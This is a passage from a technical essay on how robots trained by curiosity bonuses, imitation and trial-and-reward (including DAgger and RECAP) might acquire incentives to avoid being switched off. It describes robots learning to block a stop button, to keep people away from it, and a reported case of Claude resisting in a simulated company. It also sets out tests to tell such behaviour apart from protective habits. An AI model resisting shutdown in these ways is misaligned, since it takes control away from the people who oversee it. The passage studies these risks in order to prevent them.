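After its first look, a robot rewarded for prediction error will prefer a television showing unpredictable images, while one rewarded for learning progress, meaning improvement in its predictions, will ignore it. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (2026) describes a "playground experiment" in which a robot chose activities by how fast its predictions were improving and moved by itself from simple activities to harder ones. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, warn that measures of learning progress tend to need a lot of computation.

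Their own method gives the agent something that is always possible to predict. They take a network $f$ with random, fixed weights and train a second network $\hat f$ to reproduce its output for each image $x$ the agent sees:

$$i_t=\|\hat f(x_t)-f(x_t)\|^2.$$

The error is small for images like those the agent has already seen and large for unfamiliar ones. A surprise bonus never runs out for a tossed coin, because nobody can predict the next toss. Burda and colleagues' bonus runs out, because the second network soon learns the right output for heads and for tails. Static is harder, since each picture is new. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) identifies two other weaknesses in their method. It needs a well-chosen random network, and its bonus fades as the second network learns.

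Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005, rewards control instead of novelty. It measures how much influence an agent's next few actions, $A$, can have on the state $S'$ it ends up in:

$$\mathcal E(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s).$$

$I$ is mutual information, which here measures how much can be learned from the final state about the actions that led to it, in bits. The formula takes the highest value over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If the world is fully predictable, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. A robot in the middle of a tiled floor that can stay put or move one tile in four directions has $\log_2 5\approx 2.3$ bits. In a corner it has $\log_2 3\approx 1.6$ bits. Once switched off it has $\log_2 1=0$ bits, because it can't affect which state it ends up in. Static on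 a television doesn't increase the robot's empowerment, because the robot doesn't control it.

### Where curiosity bonuses helped

Burda and colleagues tested their random-network bonus on six Atari games where rewards are hard to find. The table gives average final scores for the same basic learning algorithm with no bonus, with a bonus for surprise, and with the random-network bonus.

| Game | No bonus | Surprise | Random network | Average human |
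|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

On Venture, agents with a bonus beat the average human, while those without one learned nothing. The bonus made little difference on Gravitar and Solaris, and on Pitfall! no version found any positive reward. The surprise bonus did badly on Montezuma's Revenge because of a real case of the noisy-television problem. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so near a doorway the agent couldn't predict which room it would end up in, and it kept moving between the two rooms.

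Even without reward from the game, an agent with the random-network bonus consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. Finishing the level was much harder because a player must save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on easier ones, and the bonus gave the agent too little reason to do so. Burda and colleagues conclude that their method can explore the results of short-term decisions but not plans that take a long time to produce results. They also note that several systems had roughly matched or beaten human experts by learning from recordings of people playing. Those systems relied on the game always responding the same way.

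*BYOL-Explore* (2022) reports that its exploration bonus beat both Pathak's and Burda's on the ten Atari games where exploration is hardest. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) changes Burda's random-network method to make its bonus more consistent.

Researchers are still testing which kinds of curiosity are most useful. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, compared 24 intrinsic rewards using the same kind of learner. The reward that best prepared an agent for new visual tasks combined novelty within the current episode with novelty over the agent's lifetime. In robotics, *Learning to See through Action* (2026) presents DySCOVER, a system that derives curiosity from the errors of both its vision model and its world model. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots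 Through Self-Exploration*, train an agent that sees, touches and hears spoken commands, and they can adjust how much weight it gives to curiosity.

These results support a limited version of premise 1. Curiosity can make a hard skill learnable when rewards are rare and there is nobody to copy. The monkeys that solved puzzles without food may have benefited in the same way. But *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as highly effective when the ordinary reward is frequent and informative. Engineers can often supply such a reward, or recordings for the system to copy.

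### Curiosity in training and curiosity at work

A robot whose builders removed its novelty bonus after training differs from one that still earns the bonus in somebody's home. The table applies the four incentive conditions to both cases.

| Condition | Bonus in training only | Bonus still active at work |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences select behaviour | Yes in training, which can leave lasting habits | Yes, if the robot keeps learning or plans to earn the bonus |
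| Switch-off lowers the score | Depends on how training treats the end of an episode | Yes, because a robot that is off finds nothing new |
| The horizon reaches past the switch-off | Depends on the discount factor and the end of the episode | Depends on the discount factor, but the bonus doesn't end with the task |
| The robot can influence the switch and has learned this or can foresee it | Only if training included a switch or something like it | Increasingly likely, because exploring may include trying the switch |

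The way training treats the end of an episode can greatly change how much a curious agent loses by being switched off. Suppose a robot in simulation is about to earn 10 points of novelty when someone switches it off. If the episode ends there and later novelty doesn't count, the robot loses all 10. Burda and colleagues let novelty count across episodes, so that "game over" only sends the agent back to the start. If the robot needs 20 steps to get back and the discount factor is 0.99, the novelty is still worth 8.2, so the robot loses only 1.8. In their tests, agents trained this way also explored more rooms.

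The same treatment can cause problems with ordinary rewards. Burda and colleagues point out that an agent could collect an easy reward near the start of a game, deliberately end the game, and repeat this forever.

The habits that a curiosity bonus produces in training remain after the bonus is removed. Once Burda and colleagues' agents had collected all the rewards they could get reliably, they often kept interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. The researchers suggest that these situations remained novel because they were hard to reach. A stop button could attract a robot for the same reason, so engineers should test how a curious learner behaves around its stop button even after they have removed the bonus.

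A novelty bonus that stays active works like a persistent goal, but in a home that changes little, the incentive it gives a robot to avoid being switched off shrinks. Suppose a house provides 8 points of novelty on the first day and the amount halves each day after that. A robot switched off for good on the first morning loses 16 points. On the sixth morning it would lose only half a point, and even a small penalty for interfering with the switch would outweigh that. A robot rewarded for surprise could keep a larger incentive for as long as the television showed static.

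Empowerment doesn't fade as a robot gets to know its surroundings. A robot that knows every corner of the house still has more control when it is on than when it is off, and a charged battery or an unlocked door gives it more. Turner and colleagues had to show that many possible rewards favour keeping options open, but an engineer who uses empowerment rewards that directly. Of the motives considered here, empowerment fits premise 2 best, but neither NoMaD nor SPOC needed it to search.

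Builders may still want a robot to have some curiosity, for instance so that it seeks out its own failures and learns from them. They could confine that curiosity to practice sessions and give it a short horizon. On Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues got better results when they discounted novelty by a factor of 0.99 per step than by 0.999, while keeping 0.999 for the game's own rewards. At 0.99, novelty 100 steps away counts for 37% of its full value, compared with 90% at 0.999.

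## Robots that learn by copying people

A robot that copies people starts with examples of success, so it doesn't have to find its first one by chance. Understanding AI, an online publication, describes a 2017 attempt to teach a robot in simulation to hammer in a nail. Training failed when the robot was rewarded only for finishing the job. With extra rewards for partial steps, it needed 50 hours of training and ended up with an awkward technique. With 25 human demonstrations, it needed about six hours and hammered better.

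In that experiment, demonstrations provided a starting point for trial and error. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, the robot learns only from demonstrations.

### From a recording to a movement

Engineers often record demonstrations by teleoperation. A person steers the robot through a task, for example with a virtual reality headset, while a computer stores the camera images, joint positions and commands. Training then raises the probability that a neural network assigns to the recorded actions.

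Imagine that operators picked up a certain mug by the handle 70% of the time and by the rim 30% of the time. If the policy uses the handle with probability $p$, its average score is

$$0.7\log p+0.3\log(1-p),$$

which is highest when $p$ is 0.7. A policy that always used the handle would get the worst possible score, even if every mug held by the rim slipped and broke. The formula has no term for broken mugs, so engineers have to remove bad recordings beforehand.

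Operators also do the same thing in different ways, such as driving to the left or the right of a chair. NoMaD avoided averaging such movements by refining random noise, and π0.5 uses a related method called flow matching. In training, a program blends a recorded run of movements $a$ with random noise $\omega$,

$$a^{\tau}=\tau a+(1-\tau)\,\omega,$$

where $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1. The network sees the blend, the camera images and the current subtask, and learns to predict the difference between the noise and the recording. If the recorded value is 0.6 and the noise is −0.4, the halfway blend is 0.1 and the difference is 1.

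When the robot is in use, it has no recording, so it starts from random noise and corrects it ten times, each time by a tenth of the predicted difference. If it starts at −0.4 and all ten steps are correct, it ends at 0.6. A different random start may take the robot around the other side of the chair, but will rarely take it into the chair.

Each prediction, called an action chunk, consists of 50 target positions covering one second of movement. The network splits the images into patches and the instruction into pieces of words, turns them all into lists of numbers, and processes them together, so the word "plate" can change how it processes the part of the image that shows a plate. Vision-language-action models are usually built from models trained on images and text from the web, so they contain some information about household objects before they are trained on any robot data.

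### What π0.5 learned from

Physical Intelligence's April 2025 paper on π0.5 describes in detail the data used to train a copying robot, though the company has since released newer models, π\*0.6 and π0.7. Black and colleagues had about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes. These recordings supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from sources including robot arms fixed in place in other homes, laboratory robots that folded shirts or ground coffee, and captioned pictures from the web.

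Experts also coached the robot in words, telling it which subtask to do next while the policy it had already learned moved the arms. They were therefore demonstrating decisions rather than movements.

To test whether the robot follows instructions, the engineers put five objects in front of it and named one. They placed that object further away than the others, so a robot that ignored the words would pick it only about 20% of the time. The table gives Black and colleagues' results for the full training data and for versions with one source removed. The new kinds of object, such as a funnel and safety goggles, were not in the robot training data.

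| Training data | Right object, familiar kinds | Put in place, familiar kinds | Right object, new kinds | Put in place, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86% | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| Without web data | 86% | 82% | 80% | 74% |
| Without laboratory robots | 74% | 67% | 67% | 49% |
| Without fixed arms in other homes | 66% | 57% | 33% | 31% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because the new objects only had to go in a drawer, whereas some of the familiar ones had to go in a sink. Within each column, recordings from other robots made a large difference, even though those robots had different bodies.

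The engineers also trained versions on data from 3 to 104 locations, and performance on four chores generally improved as the number of locations increased. The version trained on 104 did about as well as one that had trained in the test homes. For these chores, recordings from enough other places could replace the exploring an animal does to get to know a new place.

The engineers also compared ways of choosing subtasks. The robot did best when it chose its own, second best when it skipped subtasks and worked straight from the overall command, and less well when a human expert chose for it. Builders could therefore drop the readable subtask with little loss of performance, but they would lose a way of checking what the robot is about to do.

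π0.5 still made mistakes. Unfamiliar drawer handles defeated it, and its own arm sometimes hid the spill it was supposed to wipe. It could also get distracted and open and close a drawer several times while putting things away.

### How small mistakes add up

If a robot has an independent 1% chance of a mistake at each step, it completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time, since $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$. When a robot has learned by copying people, one mistake also makes the next more likely. If it nudges a plate out of reach, for example, it has to act in a situation that no operator recorded.

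Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get in 2010. Let $J$ be the total cost of a run of $T$ steps, with each step costing at most 1, and let $\epsilon$ be how often the policy $\pi$ differs from the demonstrator $\pi^*$ in situations the demonstrator met. Then

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon.$$

The robot has $T$ chances to go wrong, and each mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some problems really are this bad. They also give a better bound for a policy whose error rate is $\epsilon$ in the situations it gets itself into:

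$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon.$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can worsen the result if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. The table shows the difference for a robot with a 0.1% chance of a mistake per step.

| Steps | Chance of no mistake | Steps spoiled if the first mistake ruins the rest | Steps spoiled if each mistake costs three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
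| 100 | 90% | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 368 | 3 |

To get the better bound, Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrator's recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the collection, retrain on all of it, and repeat.
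5. Keep the version that does best on a separate check.

The training data then include the policy's own mistakes and how to recover from them. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. DAgger helps little when even the demonstrator can't undo a mistake, such as dropping and breaking a glass, because $u$ can then be as large as $T$.

Action chunks may also help. A two-minute chore takes 6,000 target positions at 50 per second, but only 120 predictions if the robot carries out each one-second chunk in full. But the robot then can't react to anything new until the current chunk ends.

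### Reliability and the supply of recordings

Long chores need very reliable stages. A chore with 20 stages succeeds 99% of the time only if each stage succeeds 99.95% of the time. According to The Robot Report, the robotics start-up Generalist AI thinks that for some tasks, a robot must succeed more than 99% of the time to be useful. The company's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports peak success rates of 99% in certain cases, after large-scale training plus more than 550 hours of recordings for the task.

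Such recordings are scarce. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) presents the largest open collection of teleoperated robot data, with 3,500 hours covering 195 tasks. The collection has more than 130,000 episodes averaging about a minute and a half, so most of them show single jobs rather than long stretches of housework.

Companies have more data, but much of it doesn't come from robots. Generalist AI's *GEN-1* announcement puts the company's collection at over half a million hours, about 140 times the size of the open one. According to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, people produced those hours by doing manual tasks while wearing pincers that recorded their movements. The company says it then needs only about an hour of robot data for each new task. These figures are the company's own. Understanding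 AI describes another start-up, Shift, that offered to clean New York apartments for free so that it could film the cleaners' work with cameras on their caps.

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the roboticist Kyle Vedder calls the field "science rich and data poor". He writes that laboratories already refine their robots with methods based on DAgger, but that people can't keep correcting a robot by hand for every new task. He expects trial and reward in simulation to replace those corrections. If he is right, making copying robots reliable will also change what their training rewards, because trial and reward selects behaviour by its results.

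### Copying the wrong cause

More data doesn't help if the robot learns the wrong lesson from it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light predicts braking very well, the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, it fails to brake for a pedestrian and drives worse than a network that can't see the dashboard.

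Extra information also made driving worse in an experiment that de Haan and colleagues cite. A policy given the car's recent path predicted held-out recordings better than one without it, but had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls a common version of this the copycat problem, in which a policy mostly repeats its last action. *CIVIL* (2025) gives an example for robot arms. If a coffee cup always stands next to a bowl in training, the robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl.

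De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then identify the subset that contains the real causes of the demonstrator's actions. With three inputs, there are eight subsets to compare. Engineers can ask the demonstrator what to do in the situations where the subsets lead to the most disagreement, or they can run the network with different subsets and keep the one that earns the most reward. A newer method, *GABRIL* (2025), uses recordings of where people look to steer the network towards the relevant inputs.

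### What copying rewards

Plain copying fails the first incentive condition because training scores a policy only on how well it matches the recorded action, not on the action's consequences. If a recording shows a person reaching for the stop button while the operator holds the robot still, a policy scores well for holding still and badly for dodging the hand, even if dodging would let it wash more dishes. The same is true of DAgger, where the robot acts during training but is still scored only on agreement with the demonstrator.

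The consequences of actions can again affect what a robot learns when engineers choose which recordings it copies. Black and colleagues kept only successful episodes for their second stage. Suppose such a filter were applied to 20 invented recordings in which somebody tries to stop the robot halfway through a task. In ten of them, the operator lets it happen and the task stays unfinished. In the other ten, the operator steers away and finishes. Filtering for success removes the first ten, so the policy learns to steer away every time. Engineers can prevent this by counting a stop that a person wanted as a success. Using reward to pick among de Haan and colleagues' candidate policies has a similar effect to filtering for success, whereas asking the demonstrator doesn't.

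### Borrowed goals and copied caution

The people in the recordings had goals, though, and a network might predict their movements best by working out what they wanted. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, distinguish trying to pick the same actions as a demonstrator from inferring the demonstrator's goals and pursuing them. A network trained to do the first might end up doing the second. With recordings from thousands of homes, inferring what each person is trying to do and then working towards it could be a more compact way to predict movements than storing a huge number of reactions. A policy that worked this way would contain a planner, and the first incentive condition would hold while it ran, even though nobody had rewarded it for results.

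An operator clearing a table will stop when a supervisor asks, and a robot that copied the operator faithfully would stop too. The risk is that the robot copies the aim of clearing the table but not the willingness to stop, much as the CoinRun agent learned to reach the end of the level instead of the coin. Training could easily miss this willingness, because recordings of people at work may contain few interruptions.

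π0.5's behavior is weak evidence for or against goal pursuit. It keeps working when people interfere with it and often needs more than one try. This could look like determination, but copying alone can produce persistence, since SPOC learned to search houses by imitating a teacher that never searched. π0.5's repeated opening and closing of a drawer looks more like a reaction to the current view than pursuit of a goal, although a short memory could also explain it. A goal the network inferred from an instruction would normally last only as long as the instruction, unless engineers gave the robot a lasting memory.

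Caution that a robot has copied from people can be mistaken for a survival instinct. An operator steering an expensive robot keeps it away from stairs, pulls its hand out of a closing drawer and drives it to the charger when the battery runs low. A robot trained on recordings of this behavior will do the same. The operator avoided the stairs to prevent a repair bill, but the robot may have learned only to turn its wheels away from them.

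### A learner that asks when it is unsure

A robot that copies people accurately enough should also copy their restraint. Cohen and colleagues formalize this idea in a theorem about a learner that cannot start over after a mistake, as most earlier theory had assumed it could.

Their learner keeps many models of the demonstrator and gives each a weight according to how well it has predicted so far. A threshold $\alpha$ determines the set $\Pi^\alpha$ of models it takes seriously. The chance that it takes an action $a$ by itself is the lowest probability that any of these models gives it:

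$$\pi^i(a)=\min_{\pi'\in\Pi^\alpha}\pi'(a).$$

The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its models assigns to it, and uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator. For example, three models might put the probability that a person would open a drawer at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the probability that the person would wait at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The learner then opens the drawer with probability 0.6, waits with probability 0.2, and asks with probability 0.2.

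Cohen and colleagues prove that the learner asks less and less often. They also prove that, as long as the learner still treats the correct model as plausible, an event that is unlikely enough with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the learner in charge. So if a robot's teachers would almost never block someone from reaching its switch, the robot would almost never do so either.

In a small simulation, the learner took over from a travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

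The theorem supports the idea but doesn't give engineers a usable safety margin. With two possible actions, a starting weight of 10% on the correct model and $\alpha$ at 0.001, the bound on the probability of a bad event in the first step is below 100% only if the demonstrator's own chance of causing it is less than about 1 in $10^{3456}$. The learner must also start with a correct model of the demonstrator among those it considers, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person. π0.5 has no such rule for stopping to ask.

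### A protective habit or an incentive to stay on

A copying robot might back away whenever somebody reaches for the stop button on its side. It may have learned this from operators who backed away from people's arms to avoid hitting them, or it may be trying to stay on until the dishes are done. De Haan and colleagues' approach suggests changing one possible cause at a time to find out which explanation is right.

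An engineer could fit each robot with a red button and a green button, one of which switches the robot off while the other plays a chime. After freezing the weights, the engineer tells half of the robots that red is the off switch and the other half that green is, and wires each robot to match. Before the main test, each robot has to press the chime button. If it presses the off switch instead, it hasn't understood the message, and the main test can't show how it responds to being switched off.

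Then, while the robot is washing up, a person tries several things:

| What the person does | If the robot has a protective habit | If it has an incentive to finish the dishes |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches for the off button | Backs away | Backs away |
| Reaches for the chime button | Backs away | Carries on |
| Reaches past it for a cup | Backs away | Carries on |
| Walks to a wall switch that cuts its power | Carries on | Tries to get in the way |
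| Reaches for the off button after the last dish | Backs away | Stays put |

The wall switch is the most informative case if no recording shows a person using one, because a robot that has only copied a reaction to arms then has nothing to copy. But a robot that ignores the wall switch hasn't necessarily passed, since it may not know what the switch does or how to interfere. The engineer can tell it about the switch and check that it understood, as with the chime. A robot that backs away from the off button even after the last dish, but not from the chime button, may have a goal that continues after the task is done.

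A robot could also resist flexibly because it is imitating people who would resist, as Boudry suggested Claude did in the simulated company. For the owner, this is as serious as resistance that comes from an incentive, because the robot may get round a safeguard in ways that nobody demonstrated.

A protective habit can be dangerous too, because a robot that backs away whenever someone reaches toward it is hard to stop in an emergency. Engineers can correct the habit with the same kind of data that produced it, by recording demonstrations in which operators hold the robot still while someone presses its stop button. Until that works, they can put the stop button on a remote control.

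## Robots that learn by trial and reward

A robot that only copies people can't be expected to work faster or more reliably than they do, and it usually does worse, because small mistakes lead it into situations the human demonstrations didn't cover. Reward lets it learn from the results of its own attempts. This can make it much better at its job, but it also means that the first incentive condition is met, since consequences now select the robot's behaviour.

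### Earlier results in navigation

In an earlier comparison of the two methods in simulated houses, PoliFormer, the reward-trained system by Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), succeeded in 85.5% of object searches, compared with 57.0% for SPOC. Reward may not explain the whole difference, because PoliFormer also had a different network and practised for hundreds of millions of steps.

*FLaRe* (Hu, Hendrix and colleagues, 2024) took a policy that had already learned by copying and trained it further, rewarding it only for completing the task. The policy succeeded in 79.5% of trials on household jobs such as finding and fetching objects in unfamiliar simulated homes, 23.6 percentage points better than the best earlier method. On real robots the gain was 30.7 points. An untrained robot would almost never have earned the reward, but this one had learned enough from copying to succeed sometimes,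 so it didn't need a curiosity bonus.

### How RECAP works

In November 2025, Physical Intelligence applied a similar combination to real robots with a method called RECAP. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, used it to train specialist versions of a vision-language-action model to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. The method works as follows:

1. Train the policy on demonstrations of the job.
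2. Let the robot attempt the job, and have a person label each attempt a success or a failure. An expert can take over by remote control to correct mistakes.
3. Train a second network, the value function, to predict how many steps remain until the job is done.
4. Use these predictions to label each action in the data "positive" or "negative".
5. Train the policy on all the actions, good and bad, with the label as an extra input.
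6. Run the robot with the label always set to "positive", and repeat from step 2 if necessary.

The reward at step $t$ of an attempt that ends at step $T$ is

$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } t=T \text{ and the attempt succeeded}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{if } t=T \text{ and it failed}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The robot takes 50 steps a second, so a 150-second espresso scores about −7,500 and a 100-second one about −5,000. The penalty $C_{\text{fail}}$ has to be large, because otherwise the robot would do best by failing quickly. Amin and colleagues don't discount later rewards, so all rewards count fully until the attempt ends, after which none count.

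The value function helps to identify which action caused a failure. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π\*0.6* (2025), gives the example of a robot that can't fit the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, into an espresso machine. The robot may have made the mistake much earlier, by picking up the portafilter at the wrong angle. A good value function will predict a longer wait or a failure as soon as the robot grips it badly.

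To score an action, RECAP compares the prediction before it with what happened over the next 50 steps and the prediction after them:

$$A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t+49} r_k+V(o_{t+50})-V(o_t).$$

$V(o_t)$ is the total reward predicted from what the robot observes at step $t$, and $A_t$ is the advantage. Suppose the value function predicts that 1,000 steps remain, so $V$ is −1,000. If it predicts 900 after another 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, because the robot is 50 steps ahead of the earlier prediction. If it instead predicts 1,020, the advantage is −70, because the robot is 70 steps behind.

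The cut-off for a "positive" label isn't always zero. Amin and colleagues generally set it so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, they lowered the share to about 10%.

Training on bad actions doesn't spoil the policy, because the label separates them from good ones. Imagine that the robot has picked up the portafilter at a good angle in 30% of attempts and at a bad angle in 70%. If 80% of the good grips and 10% of the bad ones are labelled positive, the share of good grips among the positive examples is

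$$\frac{0.3\times0.8}{0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.1}\approx77\%.$$

A policy that has learned these proportions will use the good angle 77% of the time when its label is "positive". It still predicts recorded actions, as a copying robot does, but the results of those actions now determine which ones it reproduces.

### What practice added

Practice on the robot more than doubled the number of successful jobs per hour on the espresso and varied laundry tasks, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final models succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry, which the researchers scored on one of its hardest items, a button-up shirt. Amin and colleagues report that one model made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, although the company's announcement gives the times as 5:30am to 11:30pm, which is 18 hours.

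For T-shirts and shorts, the robot improved without corrections from people, and its throughput rose by 50% over two rounds of 300 attempts each. Box assembly needed more data, with 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with corrections in each round. Throughput fell after the first round, then doubled in the second.

A stricter test measured whether RECAP could remove a single fault. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up, from a starting position in which the earlier version often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. The main text of the 2025 paper says the robot learned this without corrections, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for this test and about 1,000 without.

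In the conference version of *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) report that a model trained only on people's demonstrations and corrections did worse at folding T-shirts and shorts than one that also learned from its own attempts. They add that the more useful kind of data varied from task to task.

These are the company's own results, and people helped the robots learn by labelling attempts, correcting mistakes and resetting the scene. The robots explored mainly through random variation in their movements, with no bonus for novelty. They had a task goal that ended with each attempt, and they still got much better at hard manual jobs, which is evidence against the broad form of premise 1.

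### How to label an interruption

RECAP's reward has only two outcomes, success and failure. An engineer who keeps an attempt that somebody stopped halfway in the training data must therefore label it as one or the other, and that choice can teach the robot to avoid being stopped.

Suppose a person walks up to stop a folding robot 100 times, each time when it has 500 steps of work left. In 80 cases, the robot's arms stay clear and the person presses the stop button. In the other 20, an arm happens to swing in front of the button, the person waits, and the robot finishes after 600 steps. The penalty for failure is 5,000, and we ignore the few steps before the button is pressed.

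If a stop counts as a failure, the average score from the moment the person walks up is

$$0.8\times(-5{,}000)+0.2\times(-600)=-4{,}120.$$

Keeping clear scores 880 worse than this average, while blocking the button scores 3,520 better. The table compares other ways to treat the stopped attempts.

| Treatment of a stop | Score for keeping clear, relative to average | Score for blocking, relative to average | What the robot learns |
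|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure | −880 | +3,520 | Block the button |
| Discard the attempt | No examples left | 0 | Block the button |
| Count it as a failure, but label the operator's correction positive | Positive by rule | +3,520 | Keep clear about 80% of the time |
| Count it as a success | +120 | −480 | Keep clear, and perhaps get people to press the button |
| Charge only the 500 steps that were left | +20 | −80 | Keep clear |

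Discarding the stopped attempts removes every example in which the robot let the person reach the button. In that situation, the policy then has only examples of blocking to copy, even though blocking earned no extra reward.

In the third row, an operator takes over in the 80 attempts and holds the arms clear while a colleague presses the button. The positive examples are then 80 corrections and 20 cases of blocking. If the operator also moves the arm aside in those 20 cases, so that the stop goes through, blocking no longer leads to a finished shirt and loses its advantage. But if all these attempts still count as failures, the value function will assign a low value to situations where a person is approaching. Actions that tend to bring people over would then score poorly, and the robot could learn to keep people away before anyone reaches for the button.

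Counting a stop that someone wanted as a success works when engineers are only choosing recordings for a robot to copy, but in trial-and-reward learning it can reward the robot for getting someone to stop it. The robot loses a point for each step, so one stopped with 500 steps left avoids losing 500 more points. Deducting points for the number of steps it had left removes that gain, provided the value function estimates that number well.

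A robot can learn to prevent a stop only if its cameras show the person or the button and its movements affect whether the stop goes through. It must also block the button at least occasionally during practice, because RECAP can only reinforce behaviour that appears in its data. The robot in the experiments had two arms on a fixed base, with one camera between them and one on each wrist. If someone stopped it from a computer across the room, it could neither anticipate the stop nor prevent it. A mobile robot in a kitchen might be able to do both.

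Amin and colleagues always label an operator's corrections positive, whatever the value function predicts. They could also add the rest of a corrected attempt to the data, with labels based on its results. In their 2026 version, they compare the labeling rule for corrections to DAgger, which also treats the expert's actions as correct, and call it a practical choice that may not be the best one. They don't give a rule for attempts that somebody stops outright. Most failures in box assembly happened because the robot ran out of time, so an unfinished job already counts as a failure when nobody has interfered. An engineer who applied the same standard to interrupted jobs would get the first row of the table.

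Even then, the incentive would cover only the current attempt. Although the robot ran for 13 hours, the reward for one drink didn't include the next, so stopping between two espressos wouldn't reduce its reward.

### Learning a different goal from the reward

Even careful labelling doesn't guarantee that the robot learns the intended goal. In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun, then moved the coin. The agent often ignored the coin but still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies on its way to the end of the level, so it had kept its skills. When the researchers placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels,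 the agent ignored it much less often.

Another of their experiments is closer to the worry about gathering resources. An agent in a maze earned reward for opening chests, and each chest required a key. The training mazes had more chests than keys, so every key was worth collecting. In mazes with more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for. Training had made it seek keys whether or not they were still useful. It hadn't worked out that spare keys might be useful later.

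A folding robot that nobody interrupts during practice could likewise learn to finish the shirt even when someone wants it to stop. The CoinRun result suggests that people could prevent this by interrupting a small share of practice attempts and scoring them so that the robot gets no extra reward for blocking an interruption.

### Measuring how well a goal explains behaviour

An engineer who suspects that a robot has learned the wrong goal could compare how well different goals predict what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a number, maximum-entropy goal-directedness, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. For a single choice among $|A|$ actions, it can be written as

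$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb E_\pi\!\left[\log_2\pi_{U,\beta}(a\mid s)-\log_2\tfrac{1}{|A|}\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the robot's actual behaviour and $U$ is a goal it might have. The model $\pi_{U,\beta}$ gives higher probability to actions that help more with $U$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the probability depends on this. The measure is how many bits better this model predicts the robot's actions than random guessing does. It is zero if the goal doesn't help predict them.

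Take two versions of the delivery robot that can either stand in front of the off switch or stay away from it. The first blocks the switch 90% of the time when it has deliveries to make and 50% of the time when they have been cancelled. The second blocks it 90% of the time in both cases. If both situations are equally common, the scores in bits per choice are:

| Robot | Goal of finishing deliveries | Goal of staying on |
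|---|---|---|
| Blocks mainly when it has deliveries | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Blocks whether or not it has deliveries | 0.27 | 0.53 |

A goal of finishing deliveries better explains the first robot's behavior, and a goal of staying on better explains the second's. But the second robot could also just have a habit of standing in that spot. The measure can't distinguish this habit from a goal without more varied situations, such as a second switch in another room. It also depends on the engineer proposing the right goals and correctly modeling how the robot's actions affect them. Like a pass on the devaluation test, a high score doesn't show where the goal came from or how long it will last.

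### Copying robots that learned from reward

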